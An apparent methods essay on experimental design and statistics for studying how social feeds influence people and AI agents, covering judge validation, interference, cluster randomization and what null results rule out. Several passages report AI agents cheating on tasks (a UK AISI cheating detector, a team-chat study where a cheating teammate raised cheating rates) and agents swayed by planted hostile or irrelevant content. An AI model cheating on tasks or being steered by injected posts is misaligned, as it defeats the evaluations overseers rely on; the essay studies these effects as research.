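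To validate a judge, researchers can have people code a random sample of transcripts without knowing which group each came from or how the judge scored it. Researchers should also hide the treatment text if possible, since it reveals the group. At least two people should code each transcript, because if they often disagree, the definition of the outcome needs revising before the judge is tested against it. Agreement between several automated judges can't replace this check, since they may share the same errors. Automated judges also sometimes disagree, as in Usman and Williamson's peer-voted feed experiment.

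The sample gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it catches, and its specificity, the share of other transcripts it correctly clears. If both are the same in the treatment and control groups:

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in both groups would shrink a true difference of 20 points to 17. Errors that differ between groups are worse because they can make a treatment with no effect appear to have one. Suppose 20% of agents in each group write something hostile. The judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless transcripts in the control group and 12% in the treatment group, where agents quote the hostile posts they have read. Even if the judge catches every hostile transcript, the treatment will appear to raise hostility by 5.6 points (0.8 × 7).

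UK AISI tested an automated cheating detector against examples that people had found by hand. Because the detector could still miss some cases, UK AISI treated its counts as minimum figures. Minimum figures are reasonable for reporting how much cheating occurs, but researchers comparing two groups also need to estimate the detector's errors separately for each group, because it may miss more cases in one than in the other.

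## When readers influence each other

People on a social network read one another's posts, so changing one person's feed can affect somebody else. Suppose an experiment removes hostile posts from the treatment group's feeds, and Ana is in that group while her friend Ben is in the control group. Ana sees fewer insults and stops writing them, so Ben sees fewer too. Because of this interference, comparing Ana with Ben will miss part of the treatment's effect.

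Suppose hostility towards the other party averages 50 points under the ordinary feed. Getting the new feed lowers a person's hostility by 2 points, and having friends with the new feed lowers it by up to 3 more:

hostility = 50 − 2 × (1 with the new feed, 0 without) − 3 × (share of friends with the new feed)

| Users with the new feed | Treatment group | Control group | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
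| Almost none | 48 | 50 | −2 |
| Half | 46.5 | 48.5 | −2 |
| Everyone | 45 | nobody left | cannot be measured |

Switching everyone lowers hostility by 5, from 50 to 45. The experiment gives an estimated effect of −2, however large it is, as long as both groups have the same mix of friends.

In the large Facebook experiments, hardly any of the treatment reached the control group. Nyhan and colleagues changed the feeds of about 11,700 people when the platform had some 208 million American users, or about one user in 18,000. If participants were spread evenly, someone with 500 friends had less than a 3% chance of having a friend in the treatment group. The comparison was therefore clean, but it couldn't show what happens when everyone's feed changes, because the participants' friends still had the ordinary feed, and so did almost everyone else who read the creators and politicians the participants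 followed.

### Why the full effect could be larger or smaller

Many researchers expect small experiments to understate the effect of changing everyone's feed. If everyone saw fewer hostile posts, people would have fewer to pass on. A politician who gets most of their shares by attacking opponents has no reason to stop when a few thousand people no longer see the attacks, but might stop if nobody saw them. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team made this argument about its own small effects.

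Adaptation could also make the full effect smaller than the measured one. Once a ranking change applies to everyone, politicians and creators have a reason to find a style of attack that the classifier misses, or to move their attacks to another app. No one has tried to get around a ranking system tested on only a few thousand people. If such adaptation raised everyone's hostility by 1 point in the example, and friends had no other influence, the full effect would be −1, half of what the experiment measured.

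Experiments that pay people to leave Facebook may overstate some effects for a different reason. Someone who leaves while their friends stay misses the news those friends share there. If everyone left, friends would probably share some of that news in other ways, so people's knowledge of the news might fall less.

Facebook's product tests contain examples of both errors. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-week test of a new way to reply to Stories, which are short-lived photo and video posts. The new design hid most of the emojis behind a single button. When the team randomized individual users, viewers with the new design sent 24% fewer emoji replies. Creators with the new design still received about as many as other creators (+0.7%, give or take 2.4), because both groups of creators were getting replies from both groups of viewers. Every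 reply sent is also received, so giving everyone the new design should have cut the replies creators received by roughly 24%.

The other test was on Facebook's job listings, where the team gave jobs with few applications a higher rank. When the team randomized individual users, applications to jobs with no previous applicants appeared to rise by 72%. This estimate was too high, because once someone in the treatment group had applied for a job, a later application from the control group no longer counted. With a better design, the estimated increase was 50%.

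The two tests show that the error can go in either direction. Neither concerned political attitudes, so they don't establish its direction for a political feed.

### Randomizing groups instead of people

The better design was cluster randomization, which assigns whole groups of connected people to the same condition. For the job listings, the clusters were commuting zones, since people mostly apply for jobs near home. For Stories, software grouped users who had previously interacted. Creators in the treated clusters received 6.4% fewer emoji replies. That is closer to the truth than no change, but only about a quarter of the expected 24%. Only about 40% of the interactions were within a cluster, so much of the interference remained.

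Larger clusters would contain more of the interactions, but there would be fewer of them to compare. The cost depends on how alike people in a cluster are. If each cluster has *m* people, and the outcomes of two people in the same cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 10,000 people in 100 clusters of 100 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so the experiment is only as precise as one that randomizes about 1,700 people individually. In the jobs test, the margin of error was 5 percentage points with individual randomization and 18 with randomization by commuting zone. There are fewer than 20,000 commuting zones in the world. Karrer and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by adjusting for each cluster's behaviour before the experiment. They also run individual and cluster randomization side by side by default,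 because a difference between the two estimates is evidence of interference. They expect that many product changes don't need clusters.

Clusters are less useful for studying politicians and national news outlets, whose audiences are spread across all the clusters. To see how a politician adapts, researchers would have to change the feeds of most of that politician's audience. That could mean randomizing whole countries, and there are too few countries to get a precise answer.

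### Populations of twelve agents

A researcher can create an entire small population of AI agents, run it to the end, and start again with a different feed. Each run is a cluster with no links to any other.

In August 2026, Usman and Williamson reported 448 such trials. Each had twelve agents with assigned personas, and half of them started out for a policy and half against it. The trials covered four policies, including labels for AI-generated content and making chronological feeds the default. In each of six rounds, every agent wrote a post of up to 180 characters, updated its position and voted on up to five posts by others. The trials used seven small open-weight models, and the researchers analysed the three largest separately from the main set of four.

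They ran every combination of model, policy and random seed under four conditions, which makes 112 blocks of four matched trials. From the second round on, agents saw one of the following:

- **Control:** the topic only, with no posts.
- **Peer-ranked feed:** five of the other agents' posts from the previous round, ranked by likes.
- **One hostile source:** four ordinary posts and one from an account that always argued for the same side.
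- **Four hostile sources:** the same mix, except that the hostile post came from one of four accounts in rotation.

The feed made the agents' final posts slightly more alike. Usman and Williamson scored the similarity of each pair of posts from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions), giving rare words more weight. Similarity rose by 0.008 in the main set (95% interval 0.004 to 0.012) and by 0.011 in the larger models (0.007 to 0.015). It rose for all four policies and for six of the seven models.

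Agents can use similar words without holding the same opinion. The researchers also followed the agents that started on one preselected side of each question. In the main set, the share that stayed on that side was 3.9 percentage points lower with the feed than without it. One model, Qwen 3.5 4B, accounted for about four fifths of that drop, and the result for the larger models was inconclusive.

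### Why the trial is the unit

The agents in these trials wrote more than 32,000 posts, but Usman and Williamson based their statistics on the 112 blocks. Agents in the same trial read each other's posts, so one agent's phrase can turn up in eleven others. Counting those posts as separate evidence would be the same mistake as treating Ana and Ben as strangers. If the 72 posts in a trial had a correlation of 0.3, the formula above shows that they would carry about as much information as three independent posts. The similarity measure also has only one value per trial, because it averages all 66 pairs among the twelve final posts.

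In their theory of agent networks, Liu and colleagues describe a related loss, in which a group can effectively combine fewer independent opinions than it has agents. If *q* is the weight of each agent's initial opinion in the group's final average, the effective number of opinions is 1 ÷ Σ*q*². In a group of 100 where one agent's opinion has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective number is about four.

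Even the blocks are not fully independent, because they reuse the same seven models and four policies. More seeds would narrow the intervals for these models but would provide no evidence about other models.

### What the feed and the hostile accounts had in common

Unlike the control agents, agents in the feed condition saw other agents' posts, ranked by likes. The convergence may have nothing to do with the ranking, because any five posts about a policy supply words that an agent can reuse. Usman and Williamson acknowledge this and propose adding a condition with an unranked feed. If its five posts were chosen at random, comparing it with the control would measure the effect of exposure, and comparing it with the ranked feed would measure the effect of ranking.

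Their comparison of hostile sources controls exposure much better. Coordinated campaigns usually reach more people than a single account, so observational data can't separate the effect of the number of accounts from the effect of the number of posts people see. This comparison used matched exposure, meaning that both conditions delivered exactly 60 hostile impressions per trial, one to each of twelve agents in each of five rounds.

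With exposure matched, four sources had no reliable advantage over one. On a scale from −3 to +3, four sources moved opinion 0.057 points further towards the hostile side than one did in the main set (−0.009 to 0.125). In the larger models, the difference was −0.040 (−0.113 to 0.035). The researchers had also required in advance that the advantage appear in at least three of the four main models and in two thirds of the policies, but it appeared in three models and only two policies.

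Comparing four hostile accounts with one gives only limited evidence about coordination. Each feed contained one hostile post, so no agent saw two hostile accounts agree in the same feed. The four accounts also wrote their own versions of the argument, so the comparison varies the wording as well as the number of sources. A difference near zero could mean that both attacks worked equally well or that neither worked.

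An earlier exploratory stage of 80 trials showed that measures of what spreads can be unreliable. A keyword search found no agent repeating a planted false claim, although some had closely paraphrased it. Two language models judged the agents' positions, but their ratings matched in only 43.6% of cases and differed on the direction of the treatment's effect. Usman and Williamson therefore drew no conclusions about which remedies for misinformation work.

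### Exposure that arises inside a simulation

In many simulations, the researcher sets the starting conditions and the agents' own behaviour determines who sees what. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* reports 4,400 such runs. They placed agents in five networks of 18 to 42 accounts copied from Twitter, with either one persuader or two opposing ones, and lasted ten rounds. After each round, the researchers measured every other agent's belief in a policy statement from 0 to 1. They then fitted a regression:

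change in belief = α + β₁ × (posts seen from the persuader) + β₂ × (persuader's content passed on by peers) + error

With two persuaders, each additional post from the supporting persuader was associated with a rise in belief of 0.003 to 0.006, depending on the model, and each additional post from the opposing persuader with a fall of 0.004 to 0.007. Agents saw about 50 posts from each side, so these changes add up to between a sixth and a third of the scale. Content passed on by peers usually had a much weaker association with belief.

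With one persuader, the coefficients were close to zero and their signs varied between models. Yet in four of the five networks, 69% to 83% of the agents shifted towards the persuader by at least 0.1. If the regression measured the persuader's influence, the coefficients should have been further from zero.

The way the simulation set starting beliefs may explain this. It gave agents close to the persuader in the network a high initial belief, up to 0.9, and those agents presumably also saw the most posts, so the most exposed agents would have had the least room for their beliefs to rise. Or the first few posts may have done most of the persuading. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations. Agents could also follow and unfollow accounts, so their beliefs could affect what they saw next, as people's beliefs do.

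The regression does establish that exposure came before the change in belief it predicts. In the runs with two persuaders, the coefficients for posts seen directly from each persuader also had the same signs in all four models. But exposure was not random. The researchers did control the number of persuaders, but they calculated starting beliefs differently in the two settings, so comparing those settings also mixes two changes.

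Assigning starting beliefs at random, which the paper leaves to future work, would remove one of these problems. Researchers could go further and withhold each of the persuader's posts from each agent with probability one half. Whether an agent saw a post it was due to see would then depend only on chance, and the rest of the simulation could run as before.

### How many neighbours it takes

Interference matters most when agents respond to how many others agree. Suppose an agent changes its answer only when at least seven of its ten neighbours disagree with it. An experiment that makes one neighbour disagree will find no effect, even though making all ten disagree would change the agent's answer.

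Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found evidence of responses with this shape. They told each model that it had previously answered yes or no to a question and that a certain percentage of ten peers had given the opposite answer. As that percentage grew, the probability of switching followed an S-shaped curve, staying low at first, rising steeply and then levelling off. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini switched when only a minority did, though both models are now old.

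The researchers had assigned the "previous" answer, so in some switches the model may have been returning to the answer it would have given anyway. This could also explain one of their main findings, that it took a different amount of pressure to switch a model from yes to no than from no to yes. A model that usually answers in favour of green energy will switch more easily from an assigned "no" than from an assigned "yes".

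Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found S-shaped acceptance curves in two small models that had to accept or reject a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. Qwen2.5-3B needed three endorsements from expert peers to accept a plausible forecast, but more than nine from unreliable peers. The threshold partly reflects the prompt, because the standard instructions told the agent that it tends to accept a claim if "enough trusted peers" do. Agents told to be sceptical never accepted the claim.

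In their simulations of 30 agents, once the whole group had accepted a claim, it continued to believe it after the researchers removed the permanent believers who had helped establish it. Each agent kept the belief because its neighbours still held it. Wiping one agent's memory would therefore not remove the influence of earlier content if the agents around it still repeat that content.

A threshold can be a number of neighbours or a fraction of them. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested this by telling a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and asking whether it would share it too. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post, the model shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the model shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.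 The table shows the fraction and number of accounts needed for the probability of sharing to reach one half across four posts. Each number is the fraction multiplied by the number of accounts followed.

| Accounts followed | Share needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

As an agent follows more accounts, the proportion of them that must share a post before the agent does falls, while the number rises, so neither a fixed proportion nor a fixed number fits. The content mattered most when few accounts were involved. When one of three accounts had shared a post, the model shared a post about gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

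Baumann and Starnini then used these measurements to predict how posts would spread among 1,000 agents, and full simulations largely agreed with the predictions. This method can account for interference in a way that isn't possible with people. If researchers measure how one agent responds in every situation it could meet, they can calculate what happens when everyone's situation changes. But these agents had no memory and only shared or ignored a fixed text. Agents that write their own posts can create situations that nobody measured.

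### The disagreement over Moltbook

AI agents influence each other on Moltbook, a social network built for them, without a researcher arranging it. Li and colleagues found that agents there ignore votes, but *MoltNet* reports that they "respond strongly to social rewards".

| | Li and colleagues | *MoltNet* |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Whether an agent's next posts resemble its high-scoring posts more than its low-scoring ones | How much an agent posts, and how closely its posts match its stated persona |
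| Time window | One block of posts (for example, ten) against the next | Everything before the agent's highest-voted post against everything after it |
| Baseline | The same posts with their scores shuffled | None |
| Result | No difference from the baseline | Popular agents posted more afterwards, and 71% of agents moved away from their persona |

An agent could post more after a success without changing its subject, so the two measures need not agree. The agents also differ, because Li and colleagues' test needs at least 20 posts from an agent when it uses blocks of ten, and the average agent in the MoltNet data wrote seven. Both studies used the same software to measure similarity in meaning, so the way they represent text does not explain the disagreement.

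MoltNet measures activity as the share of an agent's posts that came after its highest-voted one. If votes had no influence and the highest-voted post were equally likely to be any of an agent's *n* posts, this share would average (*n* − 1) ÷ 2*n*, which is 33% for an agent with three posts and almost 50% for one with a hundred. MoltNet reports that the share falls from about 60% among the most popular agents to about 35% among those with little popularity, and takes this as evidence that rewards matter more to popular agents. If popular agents post more, part of that gap would appear even if votes had no influence. The 60% is higher than this calculation allows, but older posts have had longer to collect votes, which would make an agent's top post tend to come early, raising the share.

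The finding on drift from personas has a similar problem. Average similarity between an agent's posts and its persona fell from 0.345 before the top post to 0.256 after it. But MoltNet also found that similarity declined over agents' first week, in an analysis that did not take rewards into account. The study needs to compare the fall after the top post with the fall after a randomly chosen post, which might be much the same.

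Events on the platform make before-and-after comparisons even less reliable. On 9 February, 96% of new posts were formulaic messages for creating a crypto token, and such messages made up 57% of all posts in the MoltNet data. The study doesn't describe removing them from its tests of rewards. If an agent had a popular post in January and began posting token messages in February, the votes would appear to have made it post more and drift from its persona.

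Li and colleagues' shuffled scores guard against this, so their test is the more convincing of the two. It could still miss a real effect, because the top 30% of ten posts is only three posts. If the scores are close together, the choice of those three is almost arbitrary. The agents may also not have looked at their votes, in which case finding no effect wouldn't show that they resist feedback. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads.

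Zerhoudi and colleagues trace much of the agents' behaviour to the platform's instructions. Agents typically fetch a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and carry it out. They changed their behaviour immediately when the platform introduced firm limits, but ignored advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. A redesign of the checklist after 1 March halved the number of daily posts. MoltNet's data end on 28 February and Li and colleagues' paper is dated 19 February, so both predate the redesign, but the checklist had already changed several times by then. These changes reached all agents at the same time, so there is no control group, though their timing makes a coincidence unlikely.

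People also steer the accounts. A human has to verify each agent, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that many of the agents work as assistants or coding tools outside the site. An owner who sees a post do well can tell the agent to write more like it, so what looks like an agent's response to votes may be its owner's. MoltNet cites an analysis by Ning Li that used the timing of posts to separate human influence from autonomous activity and found that people had started many of the viral episodes.

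Researchers could find out whether votes matter by upvoting randomly chosen posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a similar 2013 experiment on people, in which one upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. On Moltbook, an upvote could also move a post up other agents' feeds, so researchers would need to randomize whole communities to deal with this interference. They would still measure the combined response of agents and their owners. To isolate the agents' response, researchers would have to enter their own agents, keep those agents' instructions fixed, and log whether each one ever looked at its votes.

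## What a null result can rule out

Many of the experiments described so far found "no detectable effect" on at least one outcome. The less precise the experiment, the larger the effect it could have missed.

### Intervals, detectable effects and equivalence tests

In the invented experiment with 1,000 people per group, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) ran from −3.2 to +1.2 points. This rules out a fall of five points but not a fall of three.

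The minimum detectable effect describes the design rather than the result. It is the smallest true effect that an experiment would find significant with a stated probability, usually 80%. At the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error. A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only half the time, because chance pushes half of all estimates below the true value. Another 0.84 standard errors raises the probability to 80%:

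minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error in the invented experiment is about 1.1 points, so it could reliably detect effects of about 3.1 points or more.

If researchers measure the outcome in standard deviations and put *n* people in each group, the standard error is √(2 ÷ *n*). Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations then takes:

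*n* = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 17,400 people per group

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. A survey before the treatment reduces the number, because researchers can subtract the differences between people that already existed. If the earlier answers have correlation *r* with the later ones, the required number shrinks by a factor of 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8:

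*n* = 17,400 × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 6,300 people per group

The experiment that reduced like-minded content on Facebook had about 11,700 people per group. That sample size alone would give a minimum detectable effect of 0.037, but Nyhan and colleagues report 0.019 for affective polarization. For the figure to be that low, earlier measurements of the participants must have predicted nearly three quarters of the variation in the outcome.

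To show that an effect is negligible, researchers can use an equivalence test. It assumes that the effect is at least as large as some margin, which only precise data can reject, whereas an ordinary test assumes no effect, which a small study will rarely reject. The effect passes the equivalence test if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero. Suppose the margin is 0.03 and the standard error is 0.015. An estimate of zero has a 90% interval of ±0.025 and passes, but an estimate of 0.01 has an interval from −0.015 to 0.035 and fails, even though it isn't significantly different from zero. An 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero would require about 19,000 people per group without a baseline survey.

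Researchers should choose the equivalence margin before they see the data, because afterward they could pick one just wide enough for the results to pass. Nyhan and colleagues label their equivalence analysis exploratory, so their bounds show how precise the results were but don't count as a test the results could have failed.

### What the Meta experiments exclude

The table shows how large a fall in affective polarization each of the 2020 experiments can exclude, compared with the 0.027 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues later reported for their five rankers.

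| Change | Excludes a fall larger than | Excludes a fall of 0.027? |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | about 0.03 | No |
| No reshared posts, among participants | 0.005 | Yes |
| Less like-minded content | about 0.1 | No |
| Leaving Facebook | 0.062 | No |

The figure for reshared posts comes from *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, in which Dean Eckles, who worked for Facebook until 2017, gives an interval of −0.005 to 0.030 for participants. The published papers mainly report weighted estimates, which are less precise. This lower precision is also why Nyhan and colleagues could detect an effect of 0.019 among participants but could rule out only effects of about 0.1 or more among users in general.

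Removing reshared posts and adding news are different treatments, so the one "yes" in the table doesn't contradict Stray and colleagues' result.

The effect that Piccardi and colleagues found on X is easier to distinguish from zero. If people's ratings have a standard deviation between 25 and 40 points, their 2.1-point effect is 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. That is well outside the interval for the chronological feed's effect on affective polarization. A chronological feed on Facebook therefore probably changed affective polarization less than removing hostile posts appeared to on X.

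Piccardi and colleagues' estimates may be too high. Their intervals imply minimum detectable effects of about 2.8 points for reducing hostility and 3.3 for increasing it, both larger than the estimated effects. In the experiment that reduced hostility, an estimate had to be at least 1.95 points to be significant. If the true effect was one point, any significant estimate in the right direction would have been at least about twice as large.

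Before seeing the Meta results, Eckles wrote that he expected no effect larger than 0.02 standard deviations on any survey outcome. He also expected "severe power problems", meaning that the experiments would be too small to detect such effects. An interval of ±0.03 implies a standard error of about 0.015, and an experiment that precise would detect a true effect of 0.02 only about one time in four. Anyone who shared Eckles's expectations should therefore have changed their mind very little when the result was null.

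### Whether 0.03 standard deviations matters

A shift of 0.03 standard deviations, or about 0.75 points on the thermometer scale, would be too small to notice in one person. But it can matter across a population choosing between two options. If attitudes follow a bell curve and half of people are on each side of the line between the options, moving everyone by 0.03 standard deviations carries about 1.2% of them across it, which could decide a close election. Warmth towards the other party has no such line, so it's harder to say what 0.75 points would change.

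An effect smaller than 0.03 standard deviations may still be worth having. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) combined 819 randomized experiments on Facebook and Instagram advertisements by public health organizations. On average, the advertisements raised the share of favourable answers about vaccines by 0.55 percentage points from a baseline of 55.7%, or about 0.011 standard deviations. But the campaigns reached 2.1 billion people, so the researchers, one of whom worked at Meta, estimate that the campaigns influenced 11.6 million people, at a cost of $3.41 per person influenced.

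Whether that was good value depends on what the influenced people did next. The largest effect was on whether people felt they knew how to get vaccinated, which rose by 1.23 points. The average effect on willingness to get vaccinated was not significant, and the study had no data on vaccinations.

None of these experiments could have detected the average effect on its own. Each had about 1,860 survey responses, which gives a minimum detectable effect of roughly 6.5 points if the two groups were equal in size. That is twelve times the effect found by combining the experiments. A reader who saw only a few of the null results could easily have concluded that the campaigns didn't work.

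The smallest effect worth detecting therefore depends on costs and consequences, and researchers should decide on it before they choose a sample size. Calling 0.03 "small" because it is below a conventional threshold ignores how many people the change would reach and what it would cost.

### Many outcomes and combined treatments

Of the 819 advertising experiments, 70 were significant at the 5% level. If none of the advertisements had worked, chance would have produced about 41 significant results, so Athey and colleagues estimate that up to 59% of the 70 could be false. Only 27 remained significant after a correction designed to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 10%.

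Correcting for multiple comparisons also reduces what a null result can rule out. If the correction treated all 272 of Nyhan and colleagues' null subgroup results as one set, the largest effect had to reach about 3.7 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be significant on its own. An estimate from a quarter of the participants also has twice the standard error of one from the whole sample. Together, the stricter threshold and larger standard error make the minimum detectable effect more than three times that of the main comparison. Some subgroups could therefore have responded noticeably without producing a significant result.

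Combining treatments makes an estimate more precise, but by less than the added participants might suggest. Stray and colleagues had 6,980 people across their five treatment groups and 2,729 in the control group, before dropout. With these group sizes, comparing all five treatments with the control group reduces the standard error by only about 30% relative to testing one ranker, because the control group stays the same size.

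The combined estimate also measures a different quantity, the average effect of five rankers. If one ranker reduced polarization by 0.05 standard deviations and the other four had no effect, the average reduction would be 0.01. An experiment of this size would probably miss an effect that small, and a platform that looked only at the combined result might discard the ranker that worked.

### Averages that hide a responsive group

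Suppose a feed raises affective polarization by half a standard deviation in 5% of people and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.025 standard deviations, which an interval of ±0.03 doesn't exclude. About 231 million Americans used Facebook each month in late 2020, so a null result with that interval is compatible with a large effect on 11.6 million of them.

Researchers can find such a group if something measured before the experiment identifies its members. An experiment the size of Nyhan and colleagues' would include about 1,170 of these people, enough to detect an effect of half a standard deviation easily. Without such a measure, finding them is much harder. They would increase the spread of the treatment group's answers by only about 0.6%, which is too little to detect even with 11,700 people per group.

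The same problem arises when researchers find an effect and claim that everyone shares it. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans and concluded that the effect was "consistent and bipartisan". But the standard error for a difference between two halves of a sample is twice that for the overall effect, so the experiment that reduced hostility could reliably detect only differences of about 5.6 points or more between the parties. If the effect had been 4.2 points in one party and zero in the other, the experiment would have missed the difference more than four times in ten. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't establish that the effect was bipartisan.

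### Cheap runs, few tasks and fewer models

Sample size seems to be a smaller problem with AI agents than with people. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21% in how often an agent does something takes about 25,600 independent runs per condition. An experiment with that many people per condition would be huge, but that many agent runs may cost little if the task is short.

The difficulty is the word "independent". Runs on the same task tend to have similar outcomes, because some tasks are easy and others invite mistakes. Suppose a researcher runs an agent 1,000 times on 20 tasks, or 50 times per task, and two runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.3. The formula used earlier for clusters of people gives:

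1,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.3) ≈ 64

If half the tasks contain the content under test and the other half don't, the experiment has about as much information as 64 independent runs. Repeating each task more often hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent runs cannot exceed 20 ÷ 0.3, or about 67. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over 200 tasks would give about as much information as 455 independent runs.

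It is usually better to run every task both with and without the content, which researchers call crossing the conditions within tasks. A hard task then lowers the success rate in both conditions and does not affect the difference between them. The table shows the results for a behaviour that occurs in about half of runs.

| Design, with 1,000 runs in total | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| Different tasks in each condition | 35 points |
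| Same 20 tasks in both, equal effect on every task | 7 points |
| Same 20 tasks in both, effect varies between tasks by about 10 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 fully independent runs | 9 points |

The third row matters to anyone who wants to generalize beyond the 20 tasks. If content has a strong effect on some tasks and little on others, testing only 20 leaves uncertainty that extra runs of the same tasks can't remove.

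Models are an even smaller sample than tasks. A million runs of one model can measure the effect on that model precisely but reveal almost nothing about the effect on another. In the team-chat experiment of Ozer and colleagues, a cheating teammate raised the average rate of cheating by 3.3 percentage points across seven models, but the effects on individual models ranged from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of 20. Treating those seven as a random sample of models gives a 95% interval for the average effect of about −5 to +12 points. Running each model ten times as often would barely narrow that interval. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because nobody draws models at random, and two models from one company may share much of their training.

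### An agent study that reported its limits

Few agent studies report how large an effect they could have missed. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) does. It tested whether a warning helps when a tool returns bad data that looks normal, such as a negative price. The warning identified the problem and listed other tools to try. Four models each did the same 80 tasks with and without the warnings, and the warnings raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%. The paper analysed the results by task, so four models doing the same task did not count as four independent pieces of evidence.

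Further experiments tested which part of the warning helped. A general caution that the result might be unreliable worked about as well as an exact description of the problem (43 of 114 tasks completed, against 40). Delaying the warning until a later tool result also made no detectable difference. But the minimum detectable effects were 17 to 19 points for these comparisons and 23 points for another, on retail tasks. The full warning had raised completion by only 17 points in the main experiment, so one component could have produced most of the benefit without being detected. Panthi and Abdelfattah say that their null results "cannot be interpreted as equivalence".

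The one component found to matter was the list of other tools. Removing it lowered completion by 11.4 points (95% interval 2.6 to 20.2), less than the 18 points that comparable tests could reliably detect. With some luck, an experiment can find an effect below its minimum detectable effect.

Some null results are more informative than these limits suggest. When the tools worked properly, agents completed 74 of 114 tasks both with and without the monitor that issues warnings. Only ten tasks had different outcomes, five in each direction, and the interval for the difference ran from −5.3 to +5.3 points. The minimum detectable effect was 17 points, probably because the simulation used to calculate it assumed that more tasks would change. After the data are collected, the interval is the better guide to what a result excludes. Here, it makes a large average harm unlikely, but it doesn't show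 that false alarms are harmless, since five tasks that succeeded without the monitor failed with it.

### Floors and ceilings

When an outcome is already at its floor or ceiling, a null result can't rule out influence that would push it further in that direction. In the team-chat experiment, the Claude models' cheating rate was at the floor (0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol's was at the ceiling (100%).

A count of zero can still rule out high rates. If something never happens in *n* independent runs, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. None of the 60 Claude Opus 5.5 agents with a cheating teammate cheated, so the true rate is probably below 5%. If agents in the same team behave alike, it is safer to count the 20 teams instead, which raises the limit to about 15%.

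Ceilings also affected the experiments on warnings. In the retail tasks, one kind of bad data gave orders an invalid status, and the smaller of two models completed 12% of those tasks without a warning and 40% with one. When the totals on an order didn't add up, the same model completed 70% with or without a warning. In a separate set of 32 tasks, agents completed 25 without a warning. With one, they could have completed at most seven more, a rise of 22 points, and the observed change was zero. Comparing raw percentages across these tasks would confuse how well the warning works with how much improvement was possible.

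Before the main experiment, researchers can run the agent without the content and choose tasks on which it shows the behaviour between about 20% and 80% of the time. They should use separate pilot runs for this, because a task whose rate was low by chance in the main data would tend to show a higher rate the next time, regardless of the content. Choosing tasks this way also means the experiment estimates the effect only where the agent's behaviour already varies, which is likely to be larger than the effect across everything it does. Where the model's internal probabilities are available, researchers can use them to detect changes that a yes-or-no outcome hides. If a post raised the probability of a harmful action from one in a million to one in a thousand, almost every small experiment would still record no harmful actions, but the change could matter a great deal for an agent that runs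 a million times a day.

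## A dose-response experiment on AI agents, step by step

An experiment with one treatment and one control can show that content changes what an agent does, but not how much content it takes. Anyone who wants to limit the influence needs to know this, because a filter that removes half of the hostile posts will help if each post adds a little, but will achieve almost nothing if the first post does nearly all the damage. Researchers can tell these cases apart by testing several doses.

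In this example, an AI agent is writing a report on housing costs in an invented country. Before choosing its sources, it reads a feed of 40 posts, of which 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31 disparage the Tarn Institute, an invented research body with a good record. All the results given for this agent are also invented.

### The task and the estimand

The agent reads descriptions of five institutes and must choose four. All five meet the user's criteria of published methods and a clean independent audit. An agent with no preference among them would leave Tarn out of 20% of its reports, so the omission rate can either rise or fall.

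Fixing the number of sources matters because models differ in how many they use. In Hagar's experiment, the Claude models cited about seven of the ten available articles, while the GPT models cited only about three. A model that cites nearly everything will rarely leave a source out, regardless of what it has read.

The estimand is the change in the probability that the agent leaves Tarn out when *d* of the 40 posts disparage it, compared with a feed in which none do. It applies to one dated version of a model in one harness and is averaged over a stated set of tasks and random orders of the posts. Researchers might write 100 tasks with different topics and institutes, and rotate which institute the posts disparage so that no name has an advantage.

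The disparaging posts complain about things irrelevant to the user's criteria, such as smug press releases or an ugly website. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used the same principle in *Reading Too Much into Context*. They showed five open-weight models reviews of packaging, appearance and other irrelevant features, then asked them to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. The reviews more than doubled the probability of a wrong choice. The increase was larger when the wrong product broke a requirement (13.5 points) than when it only cost more (8.1 points), so researchers can't assume that agents resist better when the mistake is worse. A second version of the Tarn task could test this by having only four of the five institutes meet the criteria, so that an agent that left Tarn out would be using a source the user had ruled out.

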